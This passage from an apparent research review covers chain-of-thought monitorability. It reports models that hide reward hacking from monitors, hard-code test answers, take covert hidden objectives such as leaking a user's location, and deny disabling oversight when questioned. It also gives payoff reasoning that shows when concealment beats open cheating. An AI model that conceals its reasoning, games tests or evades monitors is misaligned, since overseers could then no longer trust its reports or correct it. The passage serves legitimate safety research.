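Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran the most influential of these in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models multiple-choice questions with an added hint, such as an answer in the question's metadata, and examined the cases in which the hint influenced the model's answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, 39 percent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length does not show that an explanation is complete. In the experiments most relevant to reward hacking, reinforcement learning made models use the hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

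Young repeated the hint test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The share of influenced answers in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. That difference could reverse the order of two models with similar rates, but it would not close the gap between 40 and 90 percent.

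Young also found that models often acknowledged the hint in their reasoning but not in their final answers. By a keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. A user who sees only the answer would therefore miss most of the acknowledgments that a monitor of the reasoning could find.

Nobody in these experiments had penalized the models for writing about hints. The omissions seem to happen because using a hint takes so little work that a model can do it in one pass through its layers, without having to write about it. Whether it mentions the hint then depends on how inclined it is to do so.

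Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested that explanation using reward hacks that need no written reasoning. In one setting, a simulated user asked whether a delusional idea was true, and an earlier conversation showed whether this user trusted AI uncritically. The reward favored agreeing with trusting users and giving sensible answers to skeptical ones. After reinforcement learning, the model treated the two groups differently, but its chain of thought rarely explained why. In two other settings, the trained models also mentioned their hacks inconsistently. The models had learned policies in training that they could follow without writing them out in each transcript.

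So far the evidence fits the view that reasoning exposes misconduct when it is necessary and may not when it isn't. Bürger and colleagues found that this view is too simple. They used hard classification problems, among them diagnosing thyroid disease from a patient's record, and deleted one fact at a time to see how much it mattered. Suppose that a model gives the right diagnosis in 50 percent of runs when the record includes the patient's sex and in 40 percent when it does not. Then at least 10 of every 50 correct answers owe something to that fact:

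minimum share influenced = (rate with the fact − rate without it) ÷ rate with the fact = (0.50 − 0.40) ÷ 0.50 = 20 percent

If the reasoning is revealing, it should use the patient's sex as a factor in at least 20 percent of the correct answers. Bürger and colleagues counted only cases where the model had less than a 1 percent chance of answering correctly without a chain of thought, so the chain of thought could not be a justification for an answer the model already had.

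In the small model Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct thyroid diagnoses, and an entry labeled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 percent. The model's reasoning almost never cited either as a factor. To test whether the model applied these facts only at the end, the researchers took chains of thought written without the fact and inserted it at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced only about 7 percent of the full effect for sex and 14 percent for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have come from the facts shaping the written reasoning without being cited as factors.

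Bürger and colleagues conclude that it matters what the reasoning is necessary for. A model may need a chain of thought to reach its answer but not to handle the particular thing a monitor is looking for. Even when it needs the chain of thought for both, the influence of that thing may be spread thinly over many steps about something else. They expect misconduct to become visible only when it requires a long enough run of consecutive steps devoted mainly to it, and they think Emmons and Jenner's tests required this. Bürger and colleagues' own experiments did not, and they used harmless influences and models of at most 31 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

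If they are right, a monitor has a good chance of detecting an elaborate plan, such as a multi-stage break-in, but a poor chance of detecting a bias. A model that slightly favored one company in every comparison it wrote might never mention the preference.

### How far models control what their reasoning shows

An elaborate plan would stay visible only if the model couldn't disguise the reasoning it needs to work the plan out. Researchers can't easily measure deliberate evasion, so as a proxy they measure whether a model follows instructions about how to reason. If it can't keep its reasoning to five words or avoid a certain word when asked, it probably can't keep a plan out of its reasoning either.

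The first results were reassuring. *ReasonIF* (2025) found that many reasoning models follow instructions in their answers but break the same kinds of instructions in their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, asked to reason in fewer than five words, ignored the limit and got the answer right. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026 with the CoT-Control benchmark, but also found that larger models have more control over their reasoning.

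Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, tested eight such instructions, including writing the reasoning in Spanish, numbering each sentence and leaving out a given word. Average compliance was 2.9 percent for OLMo-3.1-32B and 7.8 percent for Qwen3-32B, but 50 percent for GLM-5.2, the largest of the models. Most failures occurred at the first token, because the models nearly always begin their reasoning with the same stock phrases. When they started differently, they often went on to comply. The low scores therefore partly reflect habit and are weaker evidence of inability than they first appear.

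Control over reasoning also involves more than one skill. Across twelve models, those that were good at adding things to their reasoning or changing its style tended to be worse at leaving things out, which is what hiding a plan requires. In some of the tests, models that were better at leaving things out were harder to monitor, while models that were better at additions and style were mostly easier to monitor. A developer could therefore learn little about concealment from a rise or fall in a benchmark score that averages all these instructions.

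Van Deventer and colleagues cite an experiment by Haskins and colleagues (2026), who trained models on documents about monitoring. After this training, models with more control over their reasoning were more likely to obscure it, but only for some kinds of instruction.

Developers may also fail to notice when a model acquires this ability. In October, Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any model current at the time. No one knew this when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the CoT-Control benchmark did not yet exist.

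### How a penalty rewards concealment

An obvious remedy for finding "Let's hack" in a model's chain of thought is to lower the reward whenever a monitor sees such text. Baker and colleagues tried this with a reasoning model. Early in training it worked, and the model became more capable than one trained without the penalty. With prolonged training, however, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intent.

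This happens because training against a detector also favors misconduct that the detector misses. Here, an attempt that cheats without writing about it earns the reward for the task and avoids the penalty, so it scores better than an honest attempt when the model can't solve the task honestly. If the model produces such attempts even occasionally, training will make them more common.

Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, worked out when this happens in a simple mathematical model. Success on a task earns a reward of 1. Honest work has a cost in effort, cheating has a smaller cost *k*, and hiding the cheating costs a further *c*. The monitor detects open cheating with probability *d*(open) and hidden cheating with a lower probability *d*(hidden), and detection cancels the reward. The average payoffs under the penalty are then:

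open cheating = 1 − *d*(open) − *k*

hidden cheating = 1 − *d*(hidden) − *k* − *c*

Hidden cheating gives a higher net reward than open cheating whenever the penalty it avoids, *d*(open) − *d*(hidden), is greater than the effort of hiding, *c*. Suppose that honest work takes 0.2 units of effort, cheating takes 0.05 and hiding it takes another 0.05, and that the monitor detects 90 percent of open cheating and 30 percent of hidden cheating.

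| What the model does | Payoff without a penalty | Payoff with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly on a task it can solve | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Works honestly on a task nobody can solve | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats openly | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Cheats and hides it | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Before the penalty, open cheating yields the most reward on every task. Afterwards, honest work yields the most on tasks the model can solve, so the penalty helps there. On impossible tasks, hidden cheating yields the most, with a reward of 0.60 compared with zero for honest work. In this example, hidden cheating also yields the most on uncertain tasks when the model's estimate of the chance that the task is impossible is above 25 percent. The monitor would have to catch more than 90 percent of hidden cheating on impossible tasks to make it less rewarding than honest work.

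The monitor's figures would make the penalty look more effective than it is. Suppose 20 percent of tasks are impossible and the model can identify them. Cheating falls from all tasks to 20 percent of them, but the share of tasks the monitor flags falls from 90 percent to 6 percent. A developer who assumed that the monitor still caught 90 percent of cheating would estimate that the model cheats on under 7 percent of tasks, a third of the true figure.

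Hidden cheating may also take a while to appear, because if it is rare at first, training needs time to find and reinforce it. Until then, the penalty seems to work. Baker and colleagues' result fits this pattern, with an early gain and later concealment, but they did not measure the costs and detection rates in Hochberg's equations. Hochberg says nobody has tested whether the conditions apply to language model training.

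There is also evidence that penalties can reduce misconduct. Hochberg reanalyzed training runs from an earlier project, *The Obfuscation Atlas*, in which coding models received a reward for passing a visible test and a penalty when a detector of deception flagged them. The detector read the network's internal activity, not its written reasoning. Some models learned to write solutions that passed the visible test but failed withheld ones, with a gap of more than 30 percentage points between the two pass rates. This happened in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty, but in only 13 of 90 with the strongest penalty. In some of the other runs, the models learned to evade the detector. A penalty can thus remove much of the misconduct and make the rest harder to find, as one would expect from the table.

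### The Gemini 4 Argon case

Google found the same effect by accident. In a small training run unconnected with any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts had been applied to the model's written reasoning. Google disclosed the case in October 2026, when *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the safety work on its new model. Cheng quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

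During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

A rough calculation can start with 1,000 hacks, 112 of them silent. If the number of hacks grew in line with the signs of hacking in the solutions, there were 1,260 by the end, about 459 of them silent. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Anyone tracking only the vocabulary would have thought that most of the problem had gone away.

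Google also had a rough control, a comparable run in which the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty is the likely cause of the drop in mentions, though the two runs weren't a planned experiment. The comparison doesn't explain the increase in hacking, which the model may have learned anyway. Mentions fell a great deal in the penalized run, but the model was still mentioning nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end, and one small run can't show where that share would have settled.

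### Leaving the reasoning alone

Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may have to avoid strong training pressure on a model's reasoning. A monitor may read the chain of thought, raise an alarm and block an action, but its output should not change the reward. OpenAI follows a version of this rule. According to Hochberg, when the company's misalignment monitors flag an attempt during training, the attempt keeps its reward and stays in the training data, with OpenAI citing the risk of concealment. Google also does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning, and cites the accidental run as an example of why.

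The rule still allows developers to penalize bad actions. This can also favor hidden misconduct, but developers can check for it using reasoning that was kept out of the reward. Hochberg proposes comparing the monitor used in training with an independent one that is better at detecting hidden cheating. In the example above, the training monitor flagged 6 percent of tasks. An independent monitor that caught 80 percent of hidden cheating would flag 16 percent, and the 10-point gap would reveal the hidden cheating. The check fails if the model's way of evading the first monitor also works on the second, and different false-alarm rates could produce a gap even without cheating.

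The most direct drawback is that developers have to leave some faults uncorrected even though they can plainly see them. If the reasoning contains a plan to rewrite the tests, they can't train the plan away. Training the model to reason more briefly, more politely or in a particular style also carries some risk, since Korbak and colleagues count all of these as pressure on the text. Baker and colleagues call the resulting loss of performance a "monitorability tax". In their experiment, the model trained on its monitor's verdicts was at first the more capable one, so a company might be reluctant to accept the loss.

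Developers can instead repair the flaw that rewarded the cheating. If a model gets no reward for passing tests it has changed, it gains nothing by rewriting them, whether or not it mentions doing so. In Hochberg's equations, open and hidden cheating then both have a negative payoff, and hiding has no advantage. But developers can only repair the flaws they find. If they find them by reading the model's reasoning, the flaws that remain after many rounds will tend to be those that models exploit without writing about them.

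A model's reasoning comes under some pressure to look good even when the developer follows the rule. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give answers that look good may also make its reasoning look good. Korbak and colleagues warn that showing the reasoning to users would add pressure, because offensive or embarrassing passages would become a legal and reputational problem and companies would want to clean them up.

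Korbak and colleagues do not treat the rule against training on a model's reasoning as absolute. They think it plausible, though far from clear, that such training could make models substantially better behaved, and they would accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement. But it would be hard to tell whether the improvement was real, because the reasoning is part of the evidence for it, and a model that has only learned to write well about its reasoning may produce the same text as one that has learned to reason well.

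### Signs that fade without a penalty

Keeping penalties away from the reasoning would not preserve the signal indefinitely. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a 2026 paper by Pachocki and others at OpenAI, examines two abilities that make a chain of thought less informative, which are solving problems without one and controlling what it contains. Models that predicted text better after pretraining were also better at solving problems without a chain of thought, and some changes to the network's design also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase control over the chain of thought. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

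The first of these trends makes written reasoning less necessary. A plan that takes 200 steps won't need written reasoning if a future network can complete all 200 in one pass. Some researchers are already working on designs that reason internally in long chains of numbers and might never have to put a thought into words. Flaws in the reward and pressure to compress the reasoning can also make written reasoning less revealing, though developers can sometimes repair this damage.

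In September 2026, safety researchers said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). Korbak and colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked developers to measure monitorability and publish the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on monitorability, with separate tests for ordinary conditions and for attempts to evade a monitor. On December 2, the British government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in its tests of models before release, several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening.

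## Can training make a model's reasoning more revealing?

Training causes some of this loss of monitorability, so researchers have asked whether it can also increase it. Penalizing a model whenever a monitor flags its reasoning can teach the model to hide that reasoning. Four recent methods avoid this by not using a monitor's verdict as a reward or penalty. Three change what a model writes in its chain of thought. The fourth leaves the network's parameters unchanged and puts the learned strategy into a prompt that people can read and edit.

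### Mentioning a hint before learning to exploit it

In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to acknowledge when a hint had swayed it. They call this step verbalization fine-tuning, and they did it before giving the model a reason to follow hints.

To build the training texts, the researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, its chain of thought almost never mentioned the hint. In those cases, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, edited the reasoning written without the hint as lightly as possible so that it acknowledged the hint and ended in the hinted answer. When the hint made no difference, the researchers used the reasoning written without it, so that the model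 would not learn to attribute its answers to hints that had no effect. The only two kinds of hint at this stage were a black square beside an option and a wrong first answer that the researchers had forced the model to give.

They then applied reinforcement learning with a deliberately flawed reward. On 90 percent of the questions, a hint pointed to a wrong answer and only that answer earned the reward. Five of the seven kinds of hint were new to the model, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor or an answer in the question's metadata. Every version of the model learned to follow the hints more than 99 percent of the time, so what mattered was how often it did so silently:

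undetected hacks = share of answers that follow the hint × (1 − share of those that mention it)

On the new kinds of hint, 6 percent of the fine-tuned model's responses were undetected hacks, compared with 88 percent for a model that had skipped the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had raised the rate at which the model mentioned hints that influenced its answers from 8 to 43 percent. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 94 percent, although the reward was not based on the content of the reasoning. This is probably because a chain of thought that mentions a hint usually goes on to follow it. Early in training, such attempts would earn the reward more often than attempts that ignored the hint and worked out the correct answer.

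The researchers also trained a model to ignore hints. Before reinforcement learning, this worked better than verbalization fine-tuning, with undetected hacks in only 2.5 percent of responses compared with 6 percent. But the flawed reward then taught the model to follow hints anyway. Because the earlier training had also stopped it from mentioning hints, it mentioned them only 1 percent of the time, and 99 percent of its responses were undetected hacks.

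In a harder test, Turpin and colleagues left three kinds of hint out of both stages. The model came to follow these too, and 15 percent of its responses were undetected hacks, compared with 63 percent without fine-tuning. But all seven kinds of hint were fairly similar, and the model could exploit any of them without planning. The researchers warn that the method might backfire for hacks that require planning, because a model that has learned to write about exploits may look for ones it would otherwise have missed.

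### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Verbalization fine-tuning requires examples of the misconduct, which a developer may not have. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tried to train models without such examples. Their method rewards reasoning that helps to predict the output, whatever the output is. They try to increase conditional mutual information, which measures how much the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output once the prompt is known.

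For each prompt, the model makes *n* attempts, each consisting of a chain of thought *z* and an output *o*. A program then compares the probability of each output after its own chain of thought with its average probability after all *n* chains of thought:

reward for attempt *i* = [log *p*(*oᵢ* | *zᵢ*) − log(average of *p*(*oᵢ* | *zₖ*) over all *n* attempts)] ÷ length of *oᵢ*

The model itself supplies the probabilities, so the method needs no monitor or labeled examples of misconduct. Suppose one of four attempts at a programming problem hard-codes the answers to the tests. If the model states this in its chain of thought, the hard-coded program might have a probability of 0.8 after that chain of thought and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the other three. The average is 0.25, so the part in brackets is log(0.8 ÷ 0.25), or about 1.2. If the model writes the same textbook formula in all four chains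 of thought, the hard-coded program is equally probable after each of them and the reward is zero.

Training could raise the average by making already informative chains of thought more informative, while the worst stayed opaque. Anwar and colleagues therefore cap the reward at the 75th percentile of each group, so the model gets no extra reward for improving its most informative quarter.

The reward also has a loophole. A model could start its reasoning with "First" whenever it was about to write honest code and with "To begin" whenever it was about to cheat. The opening words would predict the output perfectly, but no reader would know what they meant. To discourage such private codes, the researchers set a fixed limit on the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the outputs that follow a given chain of thought drift from those the original model would have produced after the same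 text. "To begin" did not lead to cheating in the original model, so giving it that meaning would use up the allowed divergence. The model can still change which chains of thought it writes.

The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model they had trained to pass the visible tests on programming problems without alerting a monitor that read its reasoning. In 86 percent of its attempts, its code passed the visible tests but failed withheld ones, and the monitor flagged only 1.4 percent of those attempts. They then trained the model with the new reward and didn't reward it for solving the problems.

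| Further training | Hacks | Correct solutions | Recall | False-alarm rate | Recall ÷ false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.5 |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 9.6 |
| No limit on private codes | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 2.7 |
| No cap on the reward | 25.6% | 34.0% | 47.7% | 13.8% | 3.5 |
| Reward for longer reasoning only | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 1.3 |

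The last column is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that an attempt is a hack. Before the further training, a flag carried essentially no information. With the full method, it multiplied the odds by almost ten. Removing the limit on private codes raised recall, but it caused so many more false alarms that each flag was less informative. That version also wrote code that failed even the visible tests about two thirds of the time. Extra length explains little of the gain. A model rewarded simply for writing more produced chains of thought about as long as the full method's, but the monitor caught only 3.9 percent of its hacks.

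Even after the model was trained with the full method, the monitor missed more than 60 percent of the remaining hacks. Undetected hacks fell from 85 percent of all attempts to about 17 percent, mostly because the model hacked less often, so it is unclear what the training had changed.

### Revelation and replacement

Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways monitorability can improve. In revelation, the model behaves as before, but its reasoning now shows what it is doing. In replacement, the model adopts different reasoning and behaves differently as well.

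One test problem asked for a function that converts degrees to radians and showed the expected results for 90 and 60 degrees. The concealing model gave the correct formula in its reasoning, then wrote a program that returned the right numbers for 90 and 60 and nothing for any other angle. After the further training, one copy of the model showed revelation. It submitted much the same program but wrote in its reasoning that it was handling only those specific cases, and the monitor flagged it. Another copy showed replacement, as it planned to use the standard conversion function and did so.

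To find out why the retrained model solved more problems, the researchers had the concealing model write code from the retrained model's chains of thought. It solved 47.6 percent of the problems, compared with 12.0 percent when it used its own reasoning. The retrained model solved 48.2 percent from the same chains of thought. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from better reasoning. The code that followed a given piece of reasoning had hardly changed, which is also evidence against a private code in the chains of thought.

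The training made hacks of the same kind easier to detect. The overall rise in recall isn't enough to show this, because replacement changes which hacks are left to detect, and the model might have kept only those that were always easy to spot. But on problems where both versions hacked, recall still rose from less than 2 percent before the training to 37.8 percent after it. For programs that check for a visible test's input, which was nearly the only kind of hack the concealing model had used, recall rose from 1.4 to 42.4 percent.

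Both effects also appeared in GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. The researchers had trained it on invented documents that taught it to hide product defects from customers and described a monitor that could get it shut down. When a product had a defect, the model denied it in 55.6 percent of conversations, and the monitor caught 39.5 percent of those denials. After the repair, the model denied defects in 24.5 percent of conversations and the monitor caught 93.1 percent of the denials, though the chains of thought did not get longer.

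### What gets lost when reasoning is shortened

Because every token costs money, developers may have a commercial reason to shorten a model's reasoning, even if that makes it less informative. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B with a penalty for long responses, applied only to questions it answered correctly in every attempt. A language model graded GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning on difficult science questions for legibility and coverage, and the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 after 200 training steps. When asked which of ten statements about neural networks was true, the model trained with the penalty wrote that many were false and picked the right one. The repaired model went through the statements one by one.

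The repair recovered 56 percent of the lost score on the science questions and kept 80 percent of the reduction in tokens. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24 percent. Unlike in the experiments on concealment, rewarding length alone worked comparably well here, probably because the compressed model had mostly left out steps and could put them back when given more space.

The method also helped with models that had not been degraded. On three collections of harmful requests, a monitor read unfinished chains of thought from a 7-billion-parameter model and predicted whether the answer would be safe. The method raised the monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe answers) from 64–68 percent to 70–75 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the monitor was still far from reliable.

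### When the reward contradicts the instructions

Reasoning can be uninformative even if nobody shortens it or trains the model to evade a monitor. A flawed reward for the output is enough, as Yan and Hewitt (2026) found in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They trained three models on tasks in which the reward favored something other than what the prompt asked for:

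- The prompt set a word limit, but only answers that exceeded it earned the reward.
- The prompt asked for a fair judgment between two responses that people had liked equally, but the reward favored the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude.
- The prompt asked for correct code, but only programs that passed some of the ten tests and failed others earned the reward.

The models hacked in 87 percent of their responses on average. For control models, whose reward matched the prompt, 5 percent of responses counted as hacks. A monitor that knew the stated task and read the chains of thought flagged only 18 percent of the hacks.

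The models mostly kept reasoning about the instructions in the prompt. They discussed how to stay within the word limit and then wrote up to three times as much. In some coding runs, the chain of thought shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A more capable monitor did somewhat better on the word-limit and coding tasks but no better on the judging task, because the reasoning rarely discussed which company's model had written a response. The average monitorability scores fell slightly further when Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, even though the reward then no longer conflicted with anything the model had read.

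The paper's title is a little misleading, because the scores were low throughout training rather than falling from a high starting point. The models learned a new behavior, and in most runs their reasoning never came to describe it. The coding runs in which the reasoning collapsed are the clearest cases of an actual loss.

### Training on a description of the reward

Since the models reasoned about whatever was in their prompts, Yan and Hewitt tried describing the real reward there. They assumed the developer does not know what is wrong with the reward but can see which outputs earned more. During a first training run, they saved outputs and rewards for 50 questions at regular intervals. They gave the five questions whose rewards varied most to another language model, which proposed eight descriptions of what the reward favored. They kept the description that most increased an untrained model's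 reward when added to the prompt.

They then started again from the untrained model and included the description in the prompt for only half of its attempts at each question. Training treated these attempts as if the description had not been there, so the model learned to bring it up without seeing it. The other half gave training something to compare them with. When every prompt included the description, nearly every chain of thought mentioned it, whether the reward was high or low, so training did not favor mentioning it.

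Some inferred descriptions were blunt, such as "The reward function favors the response authored by Gemini, regardless of response quality." After the second training run, the chains of thought were also blunt, with statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". Average recall rose from 18 to 85 percent.

Yan and Hewitt combine recall and false alarms in two scores that run from 0 to 1. The simpler one measures whether a monitor can tell which reward a model was trained on:

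score = share of the flawed-reward model's responses flagged × share of the control model's responses not flagged

One score rose from 0.17 to 0.59. The other, which measures whether the monitor can identify the individual responses that hack, rose from 0.13 to 0.37. The second gain is smaller partly because of how the researchers defined a hack. If a model announces that it will write faulty code and the code then fails all ten tests, the attempt does not count as a hack, and the monitor's flag counts as a false alarm.

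Other false alarms were genuine errors. In the judging task, the control model's reward favored an even split between the two responses, and the inferred description included this preference and the phrase "regardless of response quality". The monitor flagged reasoning that repeated the description, although the model was doing what its developers wanted.

A description can also be wrong. One control model, trained to write correct code, earned its reward for any program that passed all ten tests, but the reward was described as favoring code that resembled a reference solution. Training on such a description could teach a model to state a motive it doesn't have. If the description is right, the developer knows the reward is flawed before the second run begins, and fixing the reward will often be better than doing that run. The second run is most useful when the flaw is hard to fix, for example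 because it comes from human ratings.

### Putting the strategy in a prompt

Biddulph and Carroll also get a written account of what earns the reward, but in their method the text itself produces the behavior. They leave the model's parameters unchanged and use an existing program, GEPA, to improve its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's message. In each round, Qwen3-30B-A3B attempts a batch of tasks with the current prompt. A more capable model then reads the attempts and their rewards and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt earns a higher reward on the same batch, it joins a pool of candidates for later rounds.

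In one of the three settings, the reward favors agreeing with the delusions of trusting users. Another uses multiple-choice questions, half of which include a hint that points to a wrong but rewarded answer. In the third, the model has to link two words through common phrases and then criticize its own solution. A grader that reads the criticism may give the solution a lower score, so the model gets more reward by leaving the criticism out.

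The optimized prompts described such strategies plainly. One included instructions to repeat any answer the model appeared to have given earlier in the conversation and to ignore requests to reconsider. With this prompt, the model hacked on 94 percent of the hinted questions. Among models that hacked often, the prompts described the hack more consistently than the chains of thought of models trained by reinforcement learning did. The published gap may be slightly too large, because when the researchers rechecked 500 prompts and 500 chains of thought with a different judge, the share that described the hack rose by about 3 percentage points for the prompts and 10 for the chains of thought.

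A prompt can also be edited. When a language model deleted the instructions that described the hack, hacking decreased and performance on the intended task improved. Developers can use the method to investigate a model trained by reinforcement learning. If they show the trained model's responses to the model that writes the prompts, the resulting prompt describes much of what the trained model has learned.

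The approach has several limits. In two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Biddulph and Carroll tested only one model, and they chose hacks that need no written reasoning, which favored the prompts in the comparison. The models that rewrote the prompts seemed reluctant to suggest hacks, so in most runs Biddulph and Carroll told them to look for some. Prompts appeared to be more revealing even without this instruction. In rare cases, a prompt caused hacking indirectly without describing it.

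An instruction in a prompt is more like ammonia, which has its own smell, than natural gas, which needs an added odorant, because the text that reveals the hack also causes it. But this is true only of behavior that comes from the prompt. In an early version of the word task, the model rarely criticized itself whatever the prompt said, so the prompts could be optimized without mentioning self-criticism. A developer who read only the prompt would have missed that failure.

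### Could a model learn to look monitorable?

A model might learn to write reasoning that looks revealing but has little to do with its behavior. It might also be open in ordinary use but able to conceal things when it has a reason to. The four papers tested for the first problem much more thoroughly than for the second.

Turpin and colleagues checked whether their model blamed hints that had not influenced it. Before reinforcement learning, it left such hints unmentioned 97 percent of the time. Its balanced accuracy rose from 68 to 77 percent during training but then fell to 57 percent, because it had begun to mention hints almost every time. If its recall was about 94 percent by then, it was wrongly blaming the hint in roughly 80 percent of the cases where the hint had no effect. Such cases had become rare, since the model followed nearly every hint, but its mentions of hints no longer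 worked as a warning because they usually appeared whether or not the hint had influenced it.

Yan and Hewitt gave their models' chains of thought to the untrained model to see whether it would hack too. On the coding task, it hacked 58 percent of the time after reasoning from the description-trained models and 30 percent after reasoning from the original ones, so the open statements in the reasoning affected the output. On the word-limit task, the original reasoning was at least as effective at causing hacks, even though it rarely alerted the monitor. It listed so many topics to cover that the answer was bound to run long.

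Anwar and colleagues cut chains of thought short and measured how the probabilities of different outcomes changed. In both models that had learned to conceal, the reasoning influenced the output more after the repair and agreed with it more often. On the harmful requests, its influence did not increase, but the reasoning less often contained a plan that the answer did not carry out. The gains remained when the researchers deleted passages that merely copied the final answer. Biddulph and Carroll's deletion of hacking instructions served as a similar test, since the hacking largely disappeared with the text.

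Only Anwar and colleagues examined whether their training made a model better at controlling its reasoning. They used the CoT-Control benchmark, on which the original GPT-OSS-120B followed 3.2 percent of instructions about how to reason. After an adjustment for reasoning length, the compressed model followed 6.1 percent and the repaired versions followed 6.0 and 7.0 percent. By this rough measure, the repair added little or no control but did not undo the increase that came with compression.

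In all four projects, the training meant to make the model more open did not penalize it for openness. Turpin and colleagues' flawed reward, for instance, was the same whether or not the model mentioned the hack. In later training or in use, openness may put the model at a disadvantage. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether their gains would survive further training or deliberate evasion. One way to find out would be to return a repaired model to the training that first taught it to hide, and measure how quickly recall falls.

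## Can a model be trained to admit misbehavior when asked?

A developer can ask a model what it did instead of reading its reasoning, but the model may lie. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) describes earlier tests in which OpenAI's o1 took a forbidden action, such as disabling an oversight mechanism, and then mostly denied it when questioned. A model can also give a false answer without lying, by reporting that everything went well when it hasn't noticed its own mistake. Training in honesty can correct lies, but catching unnoticed mistakes requires more careful checking. Researchers disagree about whether their training has improved models' honesty or their checking.

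### From quiz mistakes to hidden objectives

Li and colleagues used a method they call self-report fine-tuning to train OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to admit harmless errors, then tested whether it would admit something worse. The training data was short conversations based on 385 high-school questions. In each conversation, a user asks a question, the assistant answers, and the user asks whether the answer was true. Every question appeared twice, once with a correct answer that the assistant confirms and once with a false answer that it admits is false. The researchers trained the model on both of the assistant's turns, so it learned to make mistakes as well as admit them.

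The test tasks were much longer, at 20 to 150 turns. The system prompt gave the model a hidden objective and told it to keep it secret. A travel assistant, for example, had to book only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. Another had to plan a day trip while sharing the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address. An AI tutor had to get the student's email address in one task and send the student a suspicious link in another. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions about whether it had a hidden objective, and they asked the same questions in control runs where it had none.

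The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective. The fine-tuned model nearly always did, and it falsely claimed to have one in at most 1 percent of control runs. Li and colleagues measure detection with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of admissions that are true):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The average score rose from 0 to 0.98. With so few false admissions, that corresponds to a recall of about 96 percent.

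It was harder to find out what the objective was. The researchers divided each objective into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it came up in at least five of ten interrogations. The fine-tuned model revealed between 28 and 100 percent of the details, depending on the task, and the original model revealed none. Giving the model an innocent cover story to use under questioning made no difference on three of the four tasks. Interrogations worked best when they began with a multiple-choice question. Questions about harm worked less well than questions about hidden objectives, partly because overpriced flights are undesirable but not obviously harmful.

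The training did not improve the model's behavior. The model completed the hidden objectives and evaded a monitor about as often as before.

### Why the admissions carried over

Training the model to admit false answers worked much less well if it hadn't also learned to give them. When the researchers supplied the false answers themselves and trained it only on the admissions, it revealed no details of its hidden objectives on any task, probably because GPT-4.1 was already honest about such answers. Before any training, it judged them correctly about 99 percent of the time. After learning to give false answers but not to admit them, it was right only 72 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50, so the admission training in the full method had some dishonesty to correct.

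Another experiment used very hard questions to which the model kept giving the same wrong answer. The model apparently believed these answers, and training it to call them false removed most of the benefit. Training it instead to report what it believed, even though that was wrong, restored much of the benefit. So the model seems to have learned something about reporting its own beliefs, which is more useful than a habit of answering "No".

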